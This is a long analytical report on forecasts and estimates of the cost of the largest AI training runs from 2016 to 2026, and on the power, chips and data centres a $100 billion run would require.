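Aschenbrenner's cluster prices grow by a factor of about 2.6 a year, close to the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues measured for the amortised cost of runs, so his forecast only required the past rate to last until 2030. He argued that revenue would make this possible, because OpenAI's had been doubling about every six months and each tenfold increase in investment had so far seemed to pay off. He thought that finding electricity and sites limited training clusters more than willingness to spend, which Cotra had tried to forecast. He also thought that a cluster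 costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, in which case the trillion-dollar cluster would come afterwards. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* revisited his projection with newer data and found that a data centre of the size he expected around 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than he had estimated.

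The economist Anton Korinek gave the highest figure for a run before the end of the decade. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, remarked in passing that if trends continued, "we may see trillion dollar training runs" by then. He also calculated that spending rose eightfold every two years, which implies lower figures. At that rate, a $1 billion run in 2024 would lead to one costing about $510 billion in 2030, and a $300 million run, which fits his description of current costs better, would lead to one costing about $150 billion.

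In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars. He expected the data centre for the largest run possible by 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment.

### Whether growth would stall after GPT-5

In 2024, some people doubted that growth could continue for even one more generation of models. One online essay argued that the number of chips in the largest runs would grow much more slowly after GPT-5. Its author assumed that GPT-5 would need about 250,000 chips, ten times as many as GPT-4, which would draw about 250 megawatts. The largest data centre the author knew of drew about 150 megawatts. Another tenfold increase in chips would need 2.5 gigawatts in one place. If building that took four years, the number of chips could grow by a factor of only about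 1.8 a year.

Critics replied that the chips did not need to be in one place. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and a project with more than a billion dollars could probably solve the remaining technical problems. Amazon had also bought a site with access to 960 megawatts of nuclear power, though it had not yet built most of the data centre. The author accepted that the chips could be in different places and cut the probability of a slowdown from 33% to 15%.

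Even the slowdown in the essay leaves growth at 1.8 times a year, which means doubling in about 14 months. If the price per chip stayed the same, spending would still grow considerably faster than Cotra had assumed.

One of the critics thought money would matter more than electricity. They argued that beyond about $10 billion to $50 billion, growth would depend on whether models kept becoming more useful, for instance by fixing software faults unaided. Scott Alexander made a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten. He estimated that each full generation of GPT cost about 30 times as much to train as the one before. Starting from a very unreliable estimate of $2.5 billion for GPT-5, this gave $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7. But he wrote that nobody would want to pay for GPT-6 if GPT-5 turned out to be only an incremental improvement. He defined a generation by the size of the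 improvement rather than by name, so his GPT-5 may not correspond to the model OpenAI released under that name, which did not get the usual hundredfold increase in computation.

### Why the two camps were so far apart

The forecasts differ partly because they were made at different times. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose success gave companies a commercial reason to train larger models. Aschenbrenner and Amodei made their forecasts after that, when they could cite revenue.

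Most of the difference between the forecasts comes from the assumed rate of growth. If the superforecasters had kept their $35 million for 2024 but let spending grow 2.4-fold a year, they would have reached $100 billion by early 2034. Their low starting point delayed that date by only a few years, while their slow growth delayed it by most of a century. Multiplying the current cost by a modest number in effect assumes that growth is nearly over, while extending the trend assumes that nothing will stop it. The second assumption had already failed quickly in the 2018 extrapolation. Cotra avoided both assumptions by working back from what companies could raise, but her derivation gives little indication of when they would choose to spend it.

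Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls Cotra "pretty close" on willingness to spend and credits her with more or less predicting the data centre boom. The boom is weaker evidence for her forecast than that suggests, because it includes capital expenditure on data centres for all uses, while she was forecasting the cost of a single training run.

Amodei has since described a limit on spending that a trend line leaves out. Data centres take one or two years to build, so a company has to order them before it knows what it will earn. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that he had explained why Anthropic could not commit to $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027, even though its revenue might reach that level if it kept growing tenfold a year. With that commitment, he said, revenue of "even $800 billion" would bankrupt the company. The $1 trillion would cover all of Anthropic's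 computing and is ten times the sum he had once mentioned for a single training run.

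## What the largest training runs have cost, 2016 to 2026

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run. Outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, how long they ran and what they were worth, and for most models at least one of these figures is partly a guess. Anyone checking the forecasts of 2020 to 2024 has to rely mostly on these estimates.

### How researchers reconstruct the cost

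Cottier and colleagues believe their cost estimates are the most thorough for models released up to the end of 2023. From a database of 796 notable models, they kept the 276 that came out after September 2015 and had an estimate of training compute. They then picked the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive models when released. Their trend therefore describes a group of leading models, while Cotra was forecasting only the most expensive run.

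To price the hardware, they collected 142 historical purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of chip. Where they had only the price of a bare GPU, they multiplied it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network. They then marked the hardware down for its age and charged the run for the value lost during training:

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

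A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The 0.32 reflects how quickly chips' performance per dollar improves. If a chip and its share of the server and network are worth $30,000 when training starts, each chip-hour costs about $1.10 before electricity ($30,000 × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year). Cottier and colleagues calculated the electricity cost from the chip's rated power, the average share of that power it draws, an allowance for cooling, and the price per kilowatt-hour.

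The 0.32 may be too low. Cottier and colleagues based it on 32-bit arithmetic, but chips have also become much faster at less precise arithmetic. Including that gain would make old chips lose value sooner and raise the estimated cost of each run. The growth rate of costs, however, hardly changes when Cottier and colleagues vary the depreciation within reasonable limits.

Google's TPUs are harder to price because Google has never sold them. Cottier and colleagues made a low estimate from manufacturing costs and a high one from the prices of comparable GPUs, then took the geometric mean. For the fourth-generation TPU, the estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100, with a mean of about $5,200. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the estimated growth in costs from 2.4 to about 3 times a year.

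A cross-check using cloud rental prices gave growth of 2.5 times a year, almost the same as the first estimate. This helps test the prices, but it can't reveal an error in the chip-hours, because both methods use the same figures for them.

The trend excludes staff costs, but Cottier and colleagues added them for four models, assuming typical pay of about $330,000 a year including equity. For GPT-3, GPT-4 and Meta's OPT-175B, they assumed that a typical listed contributor spent 20% of a full-time workload on the model, with a plausible range of 5% to 80%. Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, had 941 listed contributors, so they set a separate workload for each type of contributor and assumed about 1% of full time for 428 of them. Staff still made up 49% of its estimated cost, the highest share of the four models, though they suspect that this is too high.

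### Growth of 2.4 or 3.5 times a year

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The costs of individual models vary widely around this trend. GPT-4, at $40 million, was the most expensive run in the data, followed by Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Extending the trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives a run of about $1 billion by the start of 2027, or about $560 million to $2.3 billion using the ends of the interval.

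Epoch AI more recently estimated that training spending grows 3.5-fold a year. It also estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Dividing the ends of that interval by the yearly gain in compute per dollar of chips gives spending growth of roughly 2.7 to 4 times a year, which overlaps slightly with the earlier study's range.

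The difference probably comes mostly from the choice of models and years. A sample of language models since 2020 leaves out the game-playing and image systems of the late 2010s and gives more weight to the boom after ChatGPT. Chip prices may also matter. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar barely improved between the start of 2023 and mid-2024, before Nvidia's Blackwell generation roughly doubled it. While it was flat, nearly all growth in developers' compute had to come from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* likewise attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending.

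Comparing a few record-setting runs gives a rougher measure that is closer to Cotra's question. GPT-3 cost about $2 million in 2020, GPT-4 about $40 million, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, about $490 million. The cost rose 245-fold in roughly five years, multiplying by 2.9 each year, and the rate was about the same before and after GPT-4.

### The most expensive runs with public estimates

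Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, than about the FLOP count. Its researchers think OpenAI trained the model from about May to September 2024 in a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, which they studied in satellite images. They assumed the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading chip at the time) for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

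The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of $390 million. Combining all the low values gives $130 million and combining all the high ones gives $1.2 billion, but all three guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, there is roughly an 80% chance that the cost was between $200 million and $750 million.

Grok 4 probably cost a little more. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for 102 days. At rental prices of about $2 an hour, the run cost $490 million. Adding the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity gave the same figure.

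The agreement between the two calculations is weak evidence that $490 million is right, because both start from the same number of chip-hours. Epoch AI inferred that number from what xAI had said about Grok 3, the previous model, and from vague public statements about how much larger the new run was. The range of rental prices, $1.90 to $2.20, covers only a small part of the uncertainty.

No reliable public figure exists for the cost of training the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts training costs to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, after adjusting for inflation. That is about the cost of Grok 4, so the known record had barely risen in a year.

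The chart includes only models with enough public information to estimate their cost, so it cannot show whether costs have stopped rising. If the cost of the largest run had kept growing from Grok 4's level by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, training a model released in September 2026 would have cost $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion. Nobody outside the companies can confirm that such a run took place.

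### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in training methods. Until recently, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use reinforcement learning much more effectively. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

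It illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would achieve the same performance. The saving is approximate and depends on the benchmark. The $200 million is about half the cost implied by Epoch AI's inputs for GPT-4.5, and a footnote puts GPT-4.5's cost slightly below Grok 4's.

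OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and carefully designed problems, and each experiment takes more time and compute on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as a disaster. The lower cost of serving a smaller model may have been another reason.

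The known costs of Anthropic's models fit this account. Dario Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI reports a similar figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer could lead for a while without paying for the largest run. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even as the compute in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

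It is less certain that GPT-5 was cheap. Reinforcement learning leaves chips idle more of the time, because the model has to generate long attempts before it can learn from them. Denain and Wu assume that developers get 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, and an appendix to their article uses a lower range of 1% to 10%. With the first set of numbers, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs more than twice as much as a FLOP of pre-training, so GPT-5 may have saved proportionally less money than compute. One online commentator asked where OpenAI's billions of dollars of training compute had gone if its main model was so inexpensive, though experiments could account for most of that spending.

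Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. Developers had been expanding this kind of post-training about tenfold every four months. At that pace it would soon take up a large part of the training budget, and any further increase would then make the whole run more expensive. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but no public estimate of GPT-6 Astra's compute is available to test the prediction.

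### The final run's share of R&D compute

A company that can afford one large run may not be able to afford the research behind it if the final run is only a small part of the work. The evidence comes from one set of leaked figures and two stock-market listings. Each multiple in the last column is 1 divided by the corresponding share.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | R&D compute as a multiple of final runs |
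|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The OpenAI figure involves some guesswork. Documents seen by investors in September 2024 listed $3 billion for the year's training compute and another $1 billion as that year's share of research compute costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, so it estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. If it meant four years, training and research compute together would total $7 billion, and the share spent on final runs would fall to about 7%. The documents' figures also include projections for the last quarter.

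The final training runs of all the models OpenAI released over roughly a year cost about $500 million, most of it for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's run was the largest, and at the midpoint estimate of $390 million it took about 8% of OpenAI's R&D compute budget.

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from their listing documents, and the uncertainty is in the cost of the final runs. Denain and Wu converted each model's FLOP count into chip-hours and dollars, and matched the spending to models released one quarter later. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed total leaves out its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

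Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their budget on final runs, since they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. Three companies are too few to show whether the share rises or falls as runs get larger.

OpenAI's multiple of 10.4 is just above Cotra's range of 2 to 10 even before salaries, but it covers the whole company's research rather than one project. Cottier and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4 are closer to the cost of one project. They imply a total of about $140 million to $190 million with staff, or 3.5 to 5 times the cost of the final run, but they probably understate the cost of experiments. A multiple between 5 and 10 seems most likely for a leading developer.

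These are shares of spending. The final run's share of computation is probably higher, because experiments fail, need debugging and have to wait for other experiments, so they use chips less fully than a final run does.

### Total spending on compute

Companies' total compute bills are easier to trace than the costs of individual training runs, and much larger. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. That is a rate of almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million spent in all of 2023. Epoch AI cites an internal projection from December 2025 of a $5.2 billion loss on $4.5 billion of revenue for that year. This implies total costs of about $9.7 billion for 2025, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

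Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI started from a larger base, and the $50 billion it has committed for 2026 is still more than Anthropic's current yearly rate of spending. Developers rent most of this capacity and are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their profits, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out.

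Budgets on this scale could cover a training run costing more than $1 billion. Training GPT-4.5 took about 6% of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI spent on compute for R&D and serving users in 2024. The same share of the 2026 budgets would be almost $3 billion at OpenAI and more than $2 billion at Anthropic.

That calculation may be too generous, because R&D's share of compute spending seems to be shrinking. According to projections that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose 1.8-fold, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while its total compute spending grew considerably faster. If the 2025 total was about $17 billion, a third of the 2026 commitment, R&D's share fell from nearly three quarters to a little over half. The R&D and total figures come from different sources and may not cover the same things. Even so, the cost of a company's largest run does not necessarily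 triple when its total compute spending does.

### How Cotra's numbers have fared

Cotra's near-term figures were all too high when compared with public estimates of amortised cost.

| Date | Cotra's figure | Closest public estimate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | At least $20 million | GPT-3, about $2 million |
| End of 2021 | At least $80 million | GPT-4, about $40 million, finished in August 2022 |
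| 2025 | $1 billion | GPT-4.5, about $390 million, and Grok 4, about $490 million |

Unreleased runs could have matched the first two figures, but no evidence of any has emerged. At the end of 2023, the most expensive model in Cottier and colleagues' data had cost only $40 million, two years after the date she gave for an $80 million run. Using rental prices roughly doubles the typical estimate. GPT-4 would then have cost about $80 million, about eight months after her date, and GPT-3 would still have cost far less than $20 million.

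Cotra's forecast for 2025 came closer. Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million, roughly half of what she predicted, though its chip-hours are so uncertain that the true gap could be much smaller or larger. At the growth rate of the record-setting runs, costs would go from $490 million to $1 billion in about eight months. Cotra later doubted that anyone would complete a billion-dollar run by 2025, and she seems to have been right. Hadshar's guess of $650 million was nearer than Cotra's original figure. The 2022 superforecasters' median of $35 million for the end of 2024 was about eleven times too low.

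Cotra's forecast of the computation in the largest run was even more accurate than her forecast of its cost, because she had been too pessimistic about prices. Computation also matters more than cost in her model. She expected a billion dollars to buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest run for which it had an estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so xAI got slightly more computation than she had forecast, for half the money. A dollar bought about 10^18 FLOP, two and a half times what she had assumed in 2020. Her 2022 revision, which raised her original figure almost tenfold, was too high.

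Astral Codex Ten describes a broader comparison that John Crox published in 2025. Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 to grade Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model, in which Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Crox compared forecast and actual growth in effective compute, which is the physical computation in a training run multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The forecast was that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7, which was 3.6 from more computation multiplied by 3.0 from better algorithms.

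Almost all of the error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers and had written that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other input. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence.

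The single forecast of 3.6 times a year is hard to reconcile with Cotra's own inputs, which imply faster growth until 2025 and slower growth afterward. She assumed that spending would double every six months until 2025. Combined with her assumptions about prices and algorithms, this makes effective compute grow 6.4 to 7.5 times a year. After 2025, spending doubles every two years, and effective compute grows 2.3 to 2.6 times a year.

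It also makes it easy to mistake past data for evidence of a two-year doubling. If spending had doubled every two years from 2020, it would have risen less than sixfold by 2025, but the cost of the record run rose about 245-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Her two-year doubling starts only in 2025, so data up to that year can only be used to check her starting point. On her path, the largest run of 2026 costs about $1.4 billion, at the bottom of the range that past growth would give for September of that year.

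### Whether the largest run is still the right measure

Cotra imagined one very large computation that would produce a transformative model. Developers now often train a base model once and then improve it repeatedly, which makes it harder to say where a run begins and ends. In its estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI assumed that the company's first reasoning models, o1 and related models, added 1% to 30% to the compute already used for GPT-4o and its smaller version. For other updates of GPT-4o, it assumed 1% to 100%.

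Suppose a developer spends $400 million on a base model and then makes four updates, each costing 30% as much. Training the final model has cost $880 million in total, but the largest single run is still the first, at $400 million. Denain and Wu count a base model once even if the developer releases several versions of it, which avoids double counting when adding up a company's runs. Adding up all the training behind the latest version makes more sense for Cotra's question, because a transformative model would need all of it.

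A similar problem arises when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute used to train the larger one. If it should, GPT-5 may have been less of an exception than it appears. In a 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Venkat Somala, Anson Ho and Séb Krier warn that the meaning of "training compute" keeps changing, and that policies based on it have to change too.

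R&D compute spending avoids most of these boundary problems because it counts all of this work, and it is closer to what a company has to pay to stay at the frontier. But it also covers work on many unrelated models, so it would overstate the cost of a transformative one. Cotra's $100 billion forecast is for a training run, which takes a tenth to a quarter of the R&D compute budget, so comparing it with the whole budget would make it look much too low.

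Some R&D compute is also starting to go toward running coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for researchers, rather than training models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling about every month. Growth that fast cannot last long, but while it does, the agents compete with training runs for the same chips.

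## What a $100 billion training run would require

No public estimate puts the cost of a final training run above $1 billion, so any estimate of what a $100 billion run would require has to scale up from the cost of today's data centres. For $100 billion, a developer could buy a data centre about twice as large as the biggest one now operating. A run with an amortised cost of $100 billion would need 6 to 18 times as much equipment as that data centre.

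### The cost of a gigawatt

Companies usually describe the size of a data centre by its electrical power. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a typical site with one gigawatt of IT power (the power for its computing equipment) costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning it. The estimate is for a site that a large American cloud company fills with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each. Epoch AI assumes that grid electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average. Under these assumptions, electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, and running the equipment at maximum power all year would add only about $0.2 billion.

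To spread the construction cost over time, Epoch AI multiplies each part by a recovery factor. This is the share of the price that the owner has to earn back each year, including a return on the money tied up. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking, which corresponds to a life of five to six years at discount rates of 6% to 10%. It is 0.13 for buildings and electrical equipment, which last longer. The totals imply that about $24 billion of the $38 billion goes on servers and networking and $14 billion on the rest, so

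yearly cost per gigawatt ≈ $24 billion × 0.24 + $14 billion × 0.13 + $0.9 billion ≈ $8.5 billion

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein estimated the construction cost at $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia estimated $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably basing its figure on future, more expensive generations of chips. At these prices, $100 billion buys between 1.7 and 2.9 gigawatts.

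### The run worked out in two ways

At $38 billion per gigawatt, including the buildings, $100 billion buys a 2.6-gigawatt cluster. If the whole sum went on servers and networking, it would buy enough to fill 4.1 gigawatts, but the site would cost another $57 billion.

If $100 billion is the amortised cost, it pays for 11.8 gigawatts for a year at $8.5 billion per gigawatt. A nine-month run would therefore use 15.7 gigawatts, a six-month run 23.5 and a three-month run 47. These figures depend heavily on how long the computing equipment is assumed to last. A nine-month run would need only about 10 gigawatts if the equipment lasted three years, because each gigawatt would cost more per year, and 19 gigawatts if it lasted seven.

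Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts of IT power and the computing power of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. That is about 1.18 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. The number of physical chips is smaller because newer GPUs are faster than the H100. At Bernstein's figure of $5.9 million per 72-GPU rack, a gigawatt would power about 427,000 GPUs, and the $100 billion cluster would have 1.1 million.

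An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training never uses all of that, because chips wait for data and for each other. Assuming that 30% of it does useful work,

training compute = H100-equivalents × 10^15 × 0.3 × seconds of training

| What the $100 billion is | Length of run | IT power | H100-equivalents | Construction cost | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
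| Cost of building the cluster | 3 months | 2.6 GW | 3.1 million | $100 billion | 7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Cost of building the cluster | 9 months | 2.6 GW | 3.1 million | $100 billion | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Amortised cost of the run | 9 months | 15.7 GW | 19 million | $600 billion | 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Amortised cost of the run | 6 months | 23.5 GW | 28 million | $890 billion | 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Amortised cost of the run | 3 months | 47 GW | 56 million | $1.8 trillion | 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP |

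Training runs with an amortised cost of $100 billion all use the same amount of computation, whatever their length, because the money pays for the same number of chip-hours. A longer run just needs fewer chips at once. Each of these runs would use about 260 times the estimated computation used to train Grok 4. A three-month run on the $100 billion cluster would use about 15 times as much as Grok 4, and its amortised cost would be less than $6 billion.

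The utilisation figure is a rough assumption. If reinforcement learning took up most of the run and lowered utilisation to 15%, the training compute would halve. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast, would double the training compute.

### Comparison with existing and planned sites

A $100 billion cluster would be about 2.1 times the size of Colossus 2, and companies are already building sites on nearly that scale. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Meta's Hyperion should have less power, about 1,632 megawatts, but Epoch AI expects it to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That exceeds the $100 billion cluster's 3.1 million because Hyperion's chips will do more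 work per watt.

These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI says its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. In early November it still put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. A large site may also run many jobs at once, so Microsoft or Meta may not devote a whole site to a single training run.

If the $100 billion is an amortised cost, the run would be far larger. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, so a nine-month run would need all of them. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide through 2025, only slightly more than the nine-month run would need. The cluster for a three-month run would cost more to build than Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster.

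### The 2024 study of physical limits

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. For each physical limit, it estimated the supply in 2030, the share one developer could get, and the largest run that share would allow. The forecasts are two years old, but they are still a good framework for checking whether a run of 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP is feasible.

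| Limit | Largest run in 2030, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1 to 5 GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Power across several regions (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Communication delays between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

Together, the limits allowed a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, slightly larger than the run with an amortised cost of $100 billion at 2026 prices. Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chips.

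### Power and grid connections

A site needs more electricity than its IT equipment uses. Epoch AI estimates that at peak load only about 41% of the electricity reaches the GPUs. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, network equipment, cooling and losses. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 40% to the IT power, so the $100 billion cluster would need 3.2 to 3.7 gigawatts. The nine-month amortised run would need 19 to 22 gigawatts.

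In 2024 Epoch AI thought it unlikely that any planned American power station could supply an adjacent data centre of more than three gigawatts by 2030. The largest existing station, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts, but most established plants have already sold their output under long contracts. A cluster of this size would probably have to draw on several plants through the grid. Transmission lines take about ten years to complete, new power stations had recently waited an average of five years for a connection, and large transformers could take two years to arrive.

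Money is much less of an obstacle. Epoch AI put the capital cost of a gas plant at about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. Even 22 gigawatts of new gas plants would cost about $20 billion without carbon capture, compared with $600 billion for the data centres. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and the United States added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. But new gas plants also need pipelines, which the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, has named as a possible obstacle.

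The power supply for AI has grown faster than the 2024 study expected. The study projected about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States by 2030 and guessed that one developer could use 26% of it, or 8 gigawatts, for a single run. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the 86 sites it tracked held about 44% of the world's AI computing power. If the share is similar for the 99 sites it tracks now, the world already has roughly 36 gigawatts of AI capacity. 26% of that is about 9 gigawatts, still only a little over half of what the nine-month run would need.

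Developers will not build all the capacity they have planned. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 proposals for campuses of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. Uptime expects half of these campuses to be built, and half of those built to reach their planned power, so that only about a quarter of the planned power comes into use. The shortfall should be smaller for the sites in Epoch AI's ranking, which includes a planned data centre only after construction has started.

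### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines processors with stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers make the two separately and join them in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of either memory or packaging limits the supply of finished chips, even when factories can make plenty of processors. In 2024, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, needed only about 5% of its capacity for that generation of processors to make the two million H100s expected that year. Packaging was scarcer, and TSMC was raising its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers (the discs that carry the chips) a month at the end of 2023 to about 35,000 a month at the end of 2024. It planned to increase that capacity by 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026.

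From these plans, Epoch AI projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so the total computing power of new chips would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Epoch AI now measures growth by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, in the upper half of that range, so packaging and memory have not yet slowed supply more than expected. Broadcom, which ships Google's TPUs, shows how fast one supplier can expand. It delivered 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of two million H100s, double the previous quarter's total. Five months of deliveries at that rate would fill the $100 billion cluster.

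The amortised run would take a much larger share of the world's supply. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, buyers will have received a total of roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, fewer than the three-month version needs. The 2024 study's guess was that the developer with the most chips could put 26% of the world's stock into one run. That would be 13 million H100-equivalents, enough to finish the run in about 13 months. If sales keep growing at the same rate, 26% of the stock would be enough for a nine-month run by the end of 2027, even allowing for the extra computing power that $100 billion would buy by then.

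However, 26% is a generous guess. It assumes that the developer stops almost everything else and uses 80% of its chips for one run, whereas final runs have recently used only a small part of R&D compute. Producing more chips would help, but expanding factories is slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months to get the equipment, and that building a new one takes four to five years. It predicts that new factories will become necessary when one developer's investment in computing reaches about $300 billion. The amortised run would need at least twice that investment.

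### Construction time

A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI counts from the first visible clearing of land to the earliest evidence that the whole site can draw one gigawatt, so the figure excludes finding land, arranging power and obtaining permits. The gigawatt includes power for cooling, so a site reaches it before it has one gigawatt of IT power.

Larger investments tend to take longer. Buying chips for an existing building takes about half a year, while building a site that costs $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. If the trend at the time of the estimate had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar stock around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.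 Epoch AI added that training runs could keep growing for another year or two despite these delays, because a developer could devote more of its existing chips to training.

One of their examples now looks too pessimistic. They expected Hyperion to take four to five years and open in late 2029 or 2030, but more recent estimates have it running by January 2028, about three years after work began. They also acknowledged that xAI completed the first Colossus cluster in 122 days. That speed is harder to repeat at several gigawatts, because a data center that large needs new power supplies as well as new buildings.

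The power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, one site would pass 2.6 gigawatts in late 2027 and 15.7 gigawatts around the end of 2029. Known plans are behind this schedule, since the largest site under construction will have less than 2.3 gigawatts in mid-2028. An older trend is also slower, with power doubling every year in an Epoch AI study of AI supercomputers quoted by Human Progress. That rate would bring the largest to only 9 gigawatts in 2030.

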